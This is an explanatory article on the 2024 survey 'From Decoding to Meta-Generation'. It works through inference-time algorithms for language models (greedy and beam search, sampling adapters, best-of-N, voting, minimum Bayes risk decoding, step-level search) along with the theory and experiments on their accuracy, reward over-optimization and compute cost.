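# From Decoding to Meta-Generation: the 2024 survey of inference-time algorithms for language models

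## The survey, the tutorial and their central definitions

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Producing an essay or a proof from those probabilities requires a procedure that picks the pieces one after another. The procedure may also run the model many times, compare the results or use a calculator. Researchers call these procedures inference-time algorithms because they run when somebody uses a finished model (inference) and don't change its training.

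*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch et al., 2024) describes many inference-time algorithms for language models in one notation. Four of its eight authors, Sean Welleck, Amanda Bertsch, Alex Xie and Graham Neubig, worked at Carnegie Mellon University. The others were Matthew Finlayson at the University of Southern California, Hailey Schoelkopf at the research group EleutherAI, Ilia Kulikov at Meta's laboratory FAIR and Zaid Harchaoui at the University of Washington. They posted the survey in June 2024, revised it in November and published it the same year in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

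The survey brings together work from three research communities. Researchers in traditional natural language processing had long studied how to pick words from a model's probabilities, especially for machine translation. Researchers working on modern language models were writing programs that prompt a model repeatedly, and specialists in machine learning systems were making both kinds of method run faster. Most earlier surveys had covered only one of these topics: token-level methods, prompting or speed. Researchers in decoding, prompting, alignment and reasoning often used different terms for similar programs that call a model repeatedly.

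### From probabilities to text

Language models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given an input x and the tokens produced so far, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To turn logits into probabilities, one raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probability of a complete output y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in the light of the ones before it:

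p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · …

The network only outputs probabilities for the next token. A separate rule chooses a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, and the choice of rule matters more than one might expect. *Beyond Decoding* (Finlayson, Schoelkopf and Welleck, 2024), the slides of a tutorial based on the survey, gives an example that starts from the words "Taylor Swift is a". Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, continues with "former contestant on". The three tokens have probabilities of 0.023, 0.022 and 0.80, for a joint probability of about 0.0004. The token "singer" is less likely at the first step, at 0.012, but the continuation "singer, song" has a joint probability of about 0.0007. Greedy decoding therefore produced a less likely sequence, and also a false statement about Taylor Swift.

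The simplest alternative is to draw each token at random according to its probability. This is mathematically the same as drawing a whole sequence from p(y | x), and it reproduces exactly what the model has learned. Welleck and colleagues open their formal treatment by asking why anyone would need a more elaborate algorithm, and they return to the question at the end.

### The user's goal, formally

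They begin with what a user wants: a correct answer to a math problem, perhaps, or several summaries different enough to be worth reading side by side. They assume that the user has some measure of acceptability, A(S), which gives a number to any set S of outputs. It scores sets because the value of an output can depend on the others that come with it, as with the summaries. Rescaling the scores so that they sum to one produces a probability distribution, the target distribution q∗:

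q∗(S) ∝ A(S)

(The scores must not be negative for this to work, a condition that the survey leaves unstated.) A generator g is any procedure that returns a set of outputs each time somebody calls it. In symbols this is S ~ g, where "~" means "drawn from". The ideal generator is the one whose outputs follow a distribution as close as possible to the user's, by some measure of distance d:

arg min over g of d(q∗, g)

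Nobody can solve this as written because, as Welleck and colleagues acknowledge, we typically know neither the user's acceptability function A nor the right notion of distance. In practice, a designer substitutes a reward function r for A, and then often a scoring function v for r, such as a model trained to predict whether a solution is correct. Either substitution can introduce error, so the algorithm may optimize something other than what the user wanted.

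Within this frame the survey distinguishes three aims. One is to find the output with the highest score v. If v is the model's own probability, greedy decoding is a rough way to do this. A trained verifier can also serve as v, and the aim is then to find the output most likely to be correct. The survey's formal definitions reserve the word "decoding" for this aim, although researchers commonly use it for any method that works token by token.

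Another aim is to sample from the model, usually after adjusting its probabilities. The best-known adjustment divides every logit by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 spreads it out.

The remaining aim is to sample from a target distribution that the designer specifies and that differs from the model's own. A common form is q∗ ∝ p(y | x) · c(y), where c(y) is large for outputs with a wanted property, such as a polite style, and small for the rest. An ideal sampler reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q∗ and g to zero, which happens only when the two distributions are identical. The aims can overlap. For example, if c(y) is 1 for correct solutions and 0 for all others, every draw from q∗ is correct, so sampling from the target also maximizes the score.

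### Meta-generators

Some algorithms cannot run without another generation algorithm inside them. Best-of-N, which produces N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, needs some way of producing the N outputs but works with almost any. Welleck and colleagues coined the term meta-generation for this situation:

y ~ g(· | x, {g₁, …, g_G}, φ)

Here g is the overall strategy, g₁ to g_G are the generators it calls, and φ stands for everything else, such as a verifier, a search engine or the number of samples. A meta-generator takes an input and returns text, so it is also a generator, and one meta-generator can call another.

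The survey's first example is a short program for proving a theorem. It has two instructions, "Prove by contradiction" and "Prove by induction", and calls the model five times with each. It then makes an eleventh call, with all ten candidate proofs in the prompt, to choose the best one, and the user sees a single answer.

Welleck and colleagues sort meta-generators into four patterns, which real systems freely combine. The multiplication they use to illustrate prompting, 1432 × 293 = 419,576, can also illustrate each pattern. In a chain, one call might write a plan (multiply by 300, then subtract 7 × 1432) and the next might carry it out by computing 429,600 − 10,024. A parallel method generates, say, twenty complete solutions independently and returns the most frequent answer or the one that a verifier scores highest. Step-level search generates several candidate first steps, drops one that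 wrongly rewrites 293 as 300 − 3, and extends the better ones. Refinement starts from a finished attempt, perhaps 419,676, and generates a revision using feedback that the subtraction is off by 100.

### Chains

A chain feeds the output of one generator into the next, so y₁ ~ g₁(x), then y₂ ~ g₂(x, y₁), and so on. In the survey's example, one call drafts an outline for a story, another fills in the sections and a third cuts the result to length. Any step can also be an ordinary function, such as a Python interpreter that runs code a model has just written.

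The most influential chain has only two links. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to produce intermediate reasoning z before the answer y:

z ~ g(z | x), then y ~ g(y | x, z)

A single call can produce both the reasoning and the answer, since every token of the answer comes after the reasoning and depends on it. The two-line notation only makes that dependence visible. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, elicited such reasoning by placing a few worked examples in the prompt. With eight examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, reached the best accuracy then known on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, beating a version of GPT-3 that had received further training and a verifier. Finlayson and colleagues liken the intermediate text to a tape on which a computer can write. The model can write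 as much as a problem requires before answering.

The same notation exposes a weakness. Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, point out that the model's probability for an answer A to a question Q is really a sum over every line of thought T that could lead there:

p(A | Q) = Σ_T p(A | Q, T) · p(T | Q)

There are too many possible strings T to sum over, so a plain chain uses only one. If the plan for 1432 × 293 contains an error, the call that executes the plan will work from that error. As the tutorial slides put it, "Chaining alone does not explore the output space". The other patterns all produce alternatives or revisit earlier work.

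Longer chains break the problem into pieces. In least-to-most prompting, one call splits a question into sub-questions and later calls answer them in order. Self-Ask adds a search engine. To find out how old a director was when a film came out, such a chain would produce a sub-question about who directed it, send that to the search engine and add the result to the text. It would then do the same for the director's date of birth before answering. System 2 Attention first rewrites the question so that irrelevant details do not affect the answer. Draft-Sketch-Prove, a method for formal mathematics, outlines a proof, fills the gaps and passes the result to a proof checker.

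Chains that use tools differ in what triggers the tool. The programmer can write the call into the program at a fixed point, as Dohan and colleagues do with a calculator and a web browser. The model's output can also trigger the call. In the survey's example, the model produces "4+4" between two special markers. The generation procedure recognizes the markers, calls a calculator, and puts the result, 8, in their place before the model continues.

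By 2026 chains had become a common way to build software. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent with separate prompts for routing the request, answering it from retrieved documents, selecting tools, reviewing safety and summarizing, connected in a graph that allows branches and retries. The important measures of such a system are its end-to-end success rate, its slowest response times and its cost, and none of them can be determined from a single prompt. Some tools, such as DSPy, therefore use a program to optimize the wording of the prompts.

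### Older names for the same idea

Welleck and colleagues meant their term to cover several existing ones. One was Dohan and colleagues' "language model cascade", a probabilistic program whose variables are strings drawn from a language model. Such a program can be conditioned on an observation, such as a verifier returning "correct", to infer which lines of thought are likely given that observation. Dohan and colleagues acknowledged that this kind of inference is hard with strings, and they evaluated only rejection sampling, which draws samples and discards those that do not fit the observation. In their one experiment, a model with 137 billion parameters played both sides of Twenty Questions, with 50 conversations for each concept to be guessed, and solved 29% of the tasks.

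In *Large Language Model Programs*, Schlag, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2023) proposed embedding a model in an ordinary algorithm, so that a prompt no longer has to hold every step of a procedure. Their example answers questions from evidence and begins by filtering irrelevant paragraphs out of a large set. They also noted that the model has to follow the procedure the programmer chose, which may limit its flexibility. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) used "scaffolding" to mean a program that structures multiple calls to language models.

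"Meta-generator" is broader than any of these terms, since the generators inside need not be language models, and it connects such programs to the older theory of token-level generation. It has not replaced the alternatives. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) divides the field into parallel, sequential, hybrid and internal scaling, where "internal" means that the amount of computation varies without outside intervention. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), authors often use only two categories, parallel and sequential.

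### The tutorial

Three of the survey's authors taught a tutorial on its material in Vancouver in December 2024 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Their slides are dated December 11, but the NeurIPS schedule lists the session on the afternoon of December 10. Dai, Chen and Chechik (2024) report in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2024 Tutorials* that the organizers chose 14 tutorials, including this one, from 57 proposals, about half of them related to large language models.

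Finlayson taught the first part, on generating one token at a time. Welleck gave the introduction and the second part, on meta-generators, and Schoelkopf covered fast and efficient generation. Kulikov then moderated a panel with Beidi Chen of Carnegie Mellon, Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI, Rishabh Agarwal of Google DeepMind and McGill University, Jakob Foerster of Oxford and Meta, and Noam Brown of OpenAI.

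The survey's abstract described inference-time computation as receiving less attention than training, and the conference abstract still called it a "lesser-mentioned scaling phenomenon". The tutorial's slides instead place it third in a sequence of ways to get better results by spending more computation. From 2020, developers scaled pretraining, with larger models and datasets. From 2022, they scaled post-training, for example by fine-tuning a model on pairs of inputs and good outputs. The third approach, marked "Now", is to scale the computation spent when the model runs. The slide illustrates this with an OpenAI plot of accuracy against test-time compute.

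The slides list three ways of doing this. A system can generate extra tokens, as chain-of-thought does. It can call the generator many times; AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, sampled up to a million programs for a problem, then filtered them. Or it can use other models and tools, such as verifiers, code interpreters and search engines. Finlayson and colleagues caution in their closing slides that, in the science behind these methods, "many conclusions are based on a few tasks!"

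### Five reasons, and how long each might last

Welleck and colleagues end the survey by returning to why a single sample from the model is not enough. They give five reasons, each with a forecast.

Generation algorithms correct for flaws in the learned distribution. Plain sampling sometimes produces incoherent text because the model gives unlikely tokens too much probability, while searching for the most probable output can produce endless repetition or an empty string. The authors thought future models could plausibly avoid these flaws, and that one might even aim to make the corrective algorithms unnecessary. But some flaws may come from basic design choices, such as the formula that turns logits into probabilities, and practical remedies would remain important until researchers understand them.

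A generation algorithm can also serve an objective that the model was not trained for. For example, training text contains a good deal of offensive material, and a designer who wants to avoid it can draw many samples and keep the one that a reward function scores highest. The authors speculated that the need to serve such objectives "may withstand the test of time", since no single learned distribution will suit every use. They saw fine-tuning as a competitor because it can build a particular objective into the model. In the near term, they expected people who can use models only through a commercial interface to keep filtering and selecting outputs.

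The authors' forecast is most divided on dynamic computation, the freedom to spend more effort on harder problems. They thought models might become so reliable on some tasks that one output is enough, while exploring and backtracking at inference time would stay useful on difficult ones. But they named two developments that could make a separate search algorithm unnecessary. Architectures or training methods could give harder problems more computation automatically, or models could learn the search procedure themselves, so that a plain generation algorithm would be enough. In the nearer term, they expected users to call a model many times as a source of hypotheses inside a larger search.

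They were more confident about external information. A model alone may be unable to look up a fact missing from its training, or may waste computation on algebra that a computer algebra system does instantly, so an algorithm with access to such sources may well outperform it. Agents act in an environment and observe what happens, so their task involves outside information from the start.

The last reason is speed, since some algorithms exist only to produce the same output faster. Speed matters more in programs that call a model hundreds of times, and there are also new ways to achieve it there because many of the calls share the same opening text. Welleck and colleagues expected that faster generation would always be needed, whatever form future models take, and that new methods would keep bringing benefits for the foreseeable future.

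## What the mathematics establishes about sampling and selecting outputs

### Choosing one token at a time

Greedy decoding commits to one token at a time and can miss a more probable sequence, as in the Taylor Swift example. Beam search lowers that risk by keeping K partial texts. At each step, it extends each one with every token in the vocabulary and keeps the K most probable extensions overall. With K = 1, it is greedy decoding. Both methods approximate maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding, the search for the single most probable output.

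A wider search finds more probable text, but that text is often worse. In an example from Finlayson and colleagues, OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, using a beam of 32, wrote a biography of Swift that got stuck repeating the word "songwriter". One explanation is that the most probable output need not be a typical one. Welleck and colleagues illustrate this with 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.51¹⁰⁰, or about 5.7 × 10⁻³⁰. That is about seven times the probability of any particular sequence with 51 heads and 49 tails. But about 10²⁹ different sequences have exactly 51 heads, and their combined probability is about 8%, so a typical result is a fairly even mix of heads and tails.

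Ancestral sampling, which draws each token according to the model's probabilities, produces typical sequences. Its weakness is that it sometimes draws from the long tail of unlikely tokens. If nonsensical tokens make up 1% of the probability at every step, a 200-token text has only a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of avoiding them all. Models may have such tails because the usual training loss penalizes underestimating a token's probability more than overestimating it.

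Sampling adapters deal with the tail by changing the probabilities before each draw. With sᵢ for the logit of token i and τ for the temperature, temperature sampling uses

q(token i) = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

At τ = 0.5, the probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the earlier three-token example become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At τ = 2 they become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. As τ approaches 0, the method turns into greedy decoding.

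Truncation removes the tail of the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and nucleus (top-p) sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the same example, top-k with k = 2 and nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 both drop the last token and rescale the others to 0.73 and 0.27. The number of tokens kept varies with the shape of the distribution in nucleus sampling but not in top-k. After "My name", one continuation ("is") dominates, so nucleus sampling can keep very few tokens while top-k still keeps k.

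### Enforcing a format

A program that reads a model's output may need it in a strict format such as JSON, a common notation for structured data. One can guarantee the format by setting the probability of every token that would break it to zero. In Finlayson and colleagues' example, GPT-2 generates a record with a name and a birth year. Software first compiles the required format into a state machine, which tracks what the format allows next. GPT-2's most probable first token is a line break, at 0.36, while the opening brace has only 0.026. The state machine allows only the brace, so the brace is selected. Later, where a number must follow, the state machine rules out a quotation mark at 0.46 and allows "1989" at 0.020.

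The mask guarantees the output's form but not its content. The natural target distribution is the earlier p(y | x) · c(y), with c(y) equal to 1 for valid outputs and 0 for all others (the survey's explanation of this case reverses the two values). Rejection sampling matches this target exactly but may need a very large number of draws to find a valid output. Masking is fast but can distort the distribution. Suppose a model starts with token A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and its continuations are valid 1% of the time after A and always after B. Only about 8% of valid outputs then start with A. If A does not immediately violate the format, the mask allows it, so the model still starts with A 90% of the time and is then forced into a continuation it considers unlikely.

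### Best-of-N

Best-of-N compares complete outputs, so it needs no access to logits. The score v used to choose between them may come from a verifier or from a reward model trained on human preferences.

Its theory starts from a trade-off. A designer wants outputs with a high reward r that the original model p still finds plausible, and so looks for a distribution π that maximizes the average reward under π minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from p. (The survey's formula averages the reward under p, which would leave π no influence on it.) The solution is the reward-tilted distribution:

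q∗(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

A smaller β gives more weight to reward and less to staying close to the original model. Best-of-N also shifts probability toward high-reward outputs, and raising N has much the same effect as lowering β. For two equally likely outputs with rewards of 0 and 1, tilting with β = 1 produces the better one 73% of the time. Best-of-2 produces it 75% of the time, since it fails only when both draws are the worse one.

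Researchers long used a simple expression for how far best-of-N strays from the model:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The standard formula for the KL divergence between best-of-N sampling and the original model, log N − (N − 1)/N, gives about 1.84 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) for N = 16. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any N, because selection can at most make the better output certain. The formula is close to exact when the N samples are unlikely to include duplicates, which is plausible for long answers but false for short ones. They also showed that the best-of-N output beats a single ordinary sample at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 94%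 for N = 16.

### When the scorer is wrong

Increasing N can make the results worse, but only when v doesn't measure exactly what the user wants. Real scorers make mistakes, and best-of-N tends to select outputs that were scored too high. This problem is called reward over-optimization. For example, if one output in a thousand is nonsense that gets the top score, best-of-16 returns nonsense 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time.

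Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with models from the GPT-3 era. Human judgments were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human and labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and used them to select outputs. As N grew, the score from the large "gold" model first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

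R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β has nothing to do with the one above). They chose the formula using values of N up to 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000.

The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The decline is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. If the formula held that far, a proxy that works best at N = 100 would not lose its whole advantage until N reached about five million. Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score, but below roughly 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

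Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy score cannot explain the decline. If the proxy score were the true reward plus such noise, choosing an output with a higher proxy score would always raise the expected true reward, though by less than the increase in the proxy score. Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors must have some other structure, such as a few very large errors on unusual outputs.

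*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a newer law that also accounts for how much preference data the proxy was trained on. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies based on models of 0.6 to 4 billion, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation (R²). Both studies use a large model in place of people, so the curves describe how a small reward model differs from a large one, and people may disagree with both models.

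Theory since 2025 has made the danger of a large N precise. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the regret, the amount by which the true reward falls short of the best achievable. Their bound depends on two quantities. One is ε², the average squared error of the reward model on the model's own outputs. The other is the coverage C, which measures how rarely the model produces good answers. If a single answer is best and rewards lie between 0 and 1, C is one divided by that answer's probability, and the regret is at most, leaving out constant factors,

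e^(−N/C) + √(N·ε²)

The exponential term is roughly the chance of never drawing the best answer, and it shrinks as N grows. The square-root term is the loss from selecting with an inaccurate scorer. Best-of-N multiplies any output's probability by at most N, so it can raise the scorer's average squared error from ε² to at most N·ε². If the best answer has a probability of 1% and ε² = 0.00001, the exponential and square-root terms are 0.37 and 0.03 at N = 100, 0.007 and 0.07 at N = 500, and nearly 0 and 0.32 at N = 10,000.

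Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the regret grows this way. No algorithm that relies on the same samples and scores can guarantee a regret below ¼√(C·ε²). With a single best answer and the right N, best-of-N comes within a logarithmic factor of that limit, but it can fall short for every N when it is compared with a whole distribution of good answers.

The proposed remedy is an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which gives each output a weight that increases linearly with its reward above a cutoff. This caps how much more likely any output can become. A parameter separate from N sets the cap, so N can grow without weakening the guarantee. However, the best setting depends on C and ε, which are unknown for a new prompt.

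### Voting

Majority voting returns the most common final answer and uses no scorer. If aᵢ is the final answer of solution i, it returns the answer a that maximizes Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a], where 1[·] is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The survey's formula has a stray second sum that would make every answer tie. Weighted voting adds a verifier's score for each matching solution instead of 1.

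Accuracy does not keep climbing with N. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, proved that on a set of M questions it converges to

(1/M) Σᵢ 1[aᵢ* = arg max over a of Σ_z v(z, a) · g(z, a | xᵢ)]

Here aᵢ* is the correct answer to question i, g is the probability that the generator produces reasoning z followed by answer a, and v is the verifier's score, which is always 1 for plain voting. As the number of samples grows, the result on each question therefore settles permanently as either right or wrong.

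Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, with the rest scattered over many other answers. With enough samples, plain voting almost always picks the popular wrong answer, so it does worse than a single sample. If a verifier gives the right answer an average score of 0.8 and the popular wrong one 0.4, the weighted totals are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so weighted voting converges on the right answer. Even a mediocre verifier is enough here if it scores the right answer more than a third higher, on average, than the popular wrong one.

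Best-of-N could still fail with the same verifier, because it depends on the highest score, while weighted voting depends on average scores. If an occasional wrong solution scores 0.99 and no correct one exceeds 0.95, best-of-N will eventually select a wrong one as the number of samples grows.

Voting is also a special case of an older method from speech recognition and translation. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding returns the candidate y′ with the highest expected utility u when one compares it with everything else the model might have produced:

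arg max over y′ of Σ_y u(y, y′) · p(y | x)

Let u be 1 when y and y′ have the same final answer and 0 otherwise. The sum is then the total probability of that answer, and estimating it from N samples amounts to counting votes. Weighted voting multiplies u by v(y), the score of the solution casting the vote. The survey instead writes v(y′), the score of the candidate, which would multiply an answer's vote count by the score of just one solution. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, showed that several methods whose inventors never mentioned MBR fit this pattern. MBR also extends voting to text that has no final answer, because with a measure of similarity as u, it picks the translation or summary that agrees best with the others.

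*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) examines whether combining the two methods can avoid the weaknesses of both. It considers a system that draws N samples and may submit k answers, of which only the best counts. The paper proves that weighted voting can keep failing however large N becomes, even when the scores are exact. This can happen when wrong answers earn partial credit. For example, an answer worth 0.5 that appears 40% of the time outweighs a perfect answer that appears 10% of the time. The regret of best-of-N can grow as √(N·ε²/k).

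Their combination discards every answer whose share of the samples falls below a threshold, then submits the k highest-scoring answers that remain. Frequent answers are safer to score because a large error on one of them would noticeably raise the average error. The scorer's error on an answer with probability α is at most ε/√α. With enough samples, the regret is at most about √(C·ε²/k) plus the scorer's error on the best answer, and no method can guarantee a better rate. The proof assumes a single best answer and a threshold of 3/(4C), so it again requires knowing C. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the method scored between 86.0% and 87.4% with one submission, depending on the threshold, against 86.4% for voting and 83.6% for best-of-N. Its gain over voting there is small, and a poor threshold eliminates it.

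### Counting tokens

Arithmetic is enough to compare how many tokens some methods generate. If a full solution has T tokens, best-of-N generates N·T tokens. Suppose step-level beam search divides a solution into S steps of T/S tokens, keeps 16 partial solutions, and tries 64 continuations of each at every step. It then generates 16 × 64 × S × T/S = 1,024·T tokens, as many as best-of-1,024. With 32 continuations of each, it would generate half as many.

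Counting calls to the scorer changes the comparison. Best-of-1,024 calls the scorer once per solution, or 1,024 times, while the beam search calls it for every candidate at every step, or 10,240 times for a ten-step solution. If the scorer is a language model that has to read the problem and the work so far, scoring can easily take more compute than generating.

In refinement, the model writes a draft of T tokens, and each round adds T tokens of feedback and T of revision. Three rounds therefore generate 7T tokens, which *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* compares with 8T for best-of-8. The survey undercounts refinement's input tokens, however, at 2T_in + T per round. By its own definition of refinement, the feedback call reads the problem and the draft (T_in + T), and the revision call reads the problem, the draft and the feedback (T_in + 2T). The total is therefore at least 2T_in + 3T per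 round, and more if each call receives all earlier drafts and feedback, as the definition allows.

| Method | Output tokens | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, chosen by the model's own probabilities | 8T | 8T_in |
| Best-of-8, chosen by a prompted model | 8T + 8 | 16T_in + 8T |
| Three refinements, survey's count | 7T | 7T_in + 3T |
| Three refinements, latest draft and feedback only | 7T | 7T_in + 9T |
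| Three refinements, full history | 7T | 7T_in + 21T |

For a 100-token prompt and 500-token solutions, refinement generates 500 fewer output tokens than best-of-8. But it uses 5,200 input tokens, or 11,200 with the full history, compared with 800 for best-of-8 without a separate scorer. Which method is cheaper depends on the relative price of input and output tokens.

### A guarantee for beam search

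Methods that sample complete solutions have trouble with long ones. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes 50 steps correctly about once in 70,000 attempts. Beam search can discard bad partial solutions early, and *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves how much this can help. In the paper's setting, the algorithm has no access to the model's probabilities, so it estimates them by drawing N next tokens for each partial solution. It ranks partial solutions by estimated likelihood and uses a reward model only at the end.

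In some cases, ordinary beam search loses the correct answer at least half the time unless N exceeds c²/16, where c is one divided by the probability of the correct next token. This is because rare tokens that happen to turn up crowd out the correct one. A variant called CF-Beam drops tokens whose observed frequency is below a threshold. The N it needs grows roughly in proportion to c and to the square of the solution's length, while the number of complete samples that best-of-N needs can grow exponentially with length.

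The result requires three assumptions: the reward model has a bounded average error, a single answer is best, and at every point the correct partial solution's average log-probability per token exceeds any rival's by at least some κ > 0. Without the third assumption, a beam of width 1 can lose the correct answer at least three-quarters of the time, however large N is.

This last assumption is very strong. If a rival answer agrees with the correct one up to step t − 1 and then departs from it, the shared terms cancel, so the correct token at step t must be at least e^(κt) times as likely as any alternative. Greedy decoding with access to the exact probabilities would then find the correct answer in a single pass. The theorem therefore covers problems that are hard only because the algorithm has to estimate probabilities from samples, and excludes those where the model gives a wrong step a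 higher probability than the correct one, which is where help from search is most wanted.

The exponential growth returns in another part of the bound. The reward model's final choice can add up to 2√(C·ε²) to the regret, where C is one divided by the probability of the entire correct solution, and no amount of sampling reduces this. He and colleagues ran their main experiments on a simulated language model with ε² = 0.01. At that error, the term exceeds 1, the largest possible regret, once C passes 25, which happens at a length of 15 if each step is 80% reliable. CF-Beam also did well in the simulations at longer lengths, but the theorem doesn't explain that result.

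The threshold in the proof depends on the probability of the correct token, so He and colleagues also tested a practical version that uses a fraction of the highest observed frequency. All of these guarantees share this difficulty, because only experiments can show whether a real model and verifier satisfy the assumptions. Researchers can estimate C and ε on a benchmark with known answers, but doing so on a new problem would require the correct answer.

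## What controlled experiments show about spending more compute

### Sampling and voting

The survey's main plot shows accuracy on MATH-500 rising as best-of-N, majority voting and weighted voting use more samples, up to 1,024 per problem. The plot comes from *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), in which Sun, Yu and colleagues studied whether a verifier trained on easy problems can judge solutions to hard ones. They fine-tuned Llemma, an open mathematics model with 34 billion parameters, on problems from the lowest three of the benchmark's five difficulty levels. They trained a verifier of the same size on the same three levels to judge both single steps and final answers, then tested the two models together on all five levels.

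Greedy decoding solved 24.8% of the problems. Majority voting solved 40.8% with 16 samples and 46.0% with 256, so the first 16 samples added 16 points and the next 240 added about 5. Reranking 1,024 samples with the verifier brought accuracy to 52.5%. At that budget, weighted voting did better than majority voting or best-of-N. Earlier studies had found little difference between weighted voting and best-of-N. Sun and colleagues suspected that their verifier was weak enough for best-of-N to select wrong answers that the verifier had scored highly, which is the weakness the theory predicts for best-of-N.

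Higher accuracy on single answers didn't guarantee higher accuracy with voting. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on solutions written by ChatGPT, its greedy accuracy was higher, at 32.2%, but its accuracy when voting over 256 samples was lower, at 43.4%.

In another experiment, which used best-of-16, a 34-billion-parameter code model wrote 16 programs for each of 500 programming problems, and a verifier chose one. At least one of the 16 programs was correct for 21.4% of the problems, but the verifier chose a correct one for only 13.0%.

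More votes can even lower accuracy. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions from four datasets. On 500 questions about whether evidence supports a claim, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls grew from 2 to 1,000. They attributed the fall to a mixture of easy questions, where the model's most common answer is right, and hard questions, where its most common answer is wrong. GPT-3.5 answered one easy question correctly 67% of the time. On a hard one, it gave the right answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time.

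Suppose that every question has two possible answers, and that a model is right 85% of the time on three-fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. A single sample is right 67% of the time overall. Voting raises this to 70.4% with three samples and 71.1% with five, because the easy questions improve quickly. Accuracy then slips to 70.9% with seven samples and eventually approaches 60%, as the model loses the hard questions altogether. The paper's formula for the best number of votes gives 5.2 in this case, which agrees. (Its theorem about when accuracy rises and then falls has the condition on the share of easy questions backwards.)

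### Searching step by step

The designer of a step-level search chooses what counts as a state (usually the problem and the solution so far), how to move to a new state (usually by generating one more step), which value function to use to estimate how promising each state is, and how to decide which states to extend.

Reward Balanced Search (REBASE), which *Inference Scaling Laws* introduced, uses a process reward model as its value function. This is a verifier that scores partial solutions. If the remaining budget is B and branch i has the score vᵢ, the branch receives this many continuations:

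round(B · exp(vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/τ))

With a budget of 16 and τ = 0.2, three branches scoring 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 receive 14, 2 and 0 continuations. At τ = 1, they receive 8, 5 and 3. REBASE reduces the budget each time a solution is complete and stops when it has the requested number of solutions. Best-of-N or weighted voting then chooses among them.

The best-known alternative is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), central to the Go program AlphaGo. It typically estimates how good a state is by playing on from it to the end. Welleck and colleagues point out that AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move, which would take too much compute to be practical with a large language model. Unlike Go, most writing tasks also have no natural division into moves and no clear winner.

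A fair comparison has to hold computation fixed. The survey follows *Inference Scaling Laws* in stating the problem as a choice of model size M, number of generated tokens T and generator g that minimizes the error rate E for a compute budget C:

arg min over M, T, g of E(M, T, g), subject to c(M, T, g) = C

To study this, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Llemma and another open model, Mistral-7B, and scored all their solutions with one 34-billion-parameter verifier. The results on MATH-500 with weighted voting were:

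| Model | Method | Solutions | Compute (10¹⁴ operations) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Sampling | 256 | 8.70 | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | REBASE | 32 | 1.36 | 45.0% |
| Llemma-7B | Sampling | 256 | 10.0 | 45.5% |
| Llemma-7B | REBASE | 32 | 1.48 | 46.8% |
| Llemma-34B | Sampling | 64 | 12.1 | 46.7% |
| Llemma-34B | REBASE | 32 | 7.08 | 49.2% |

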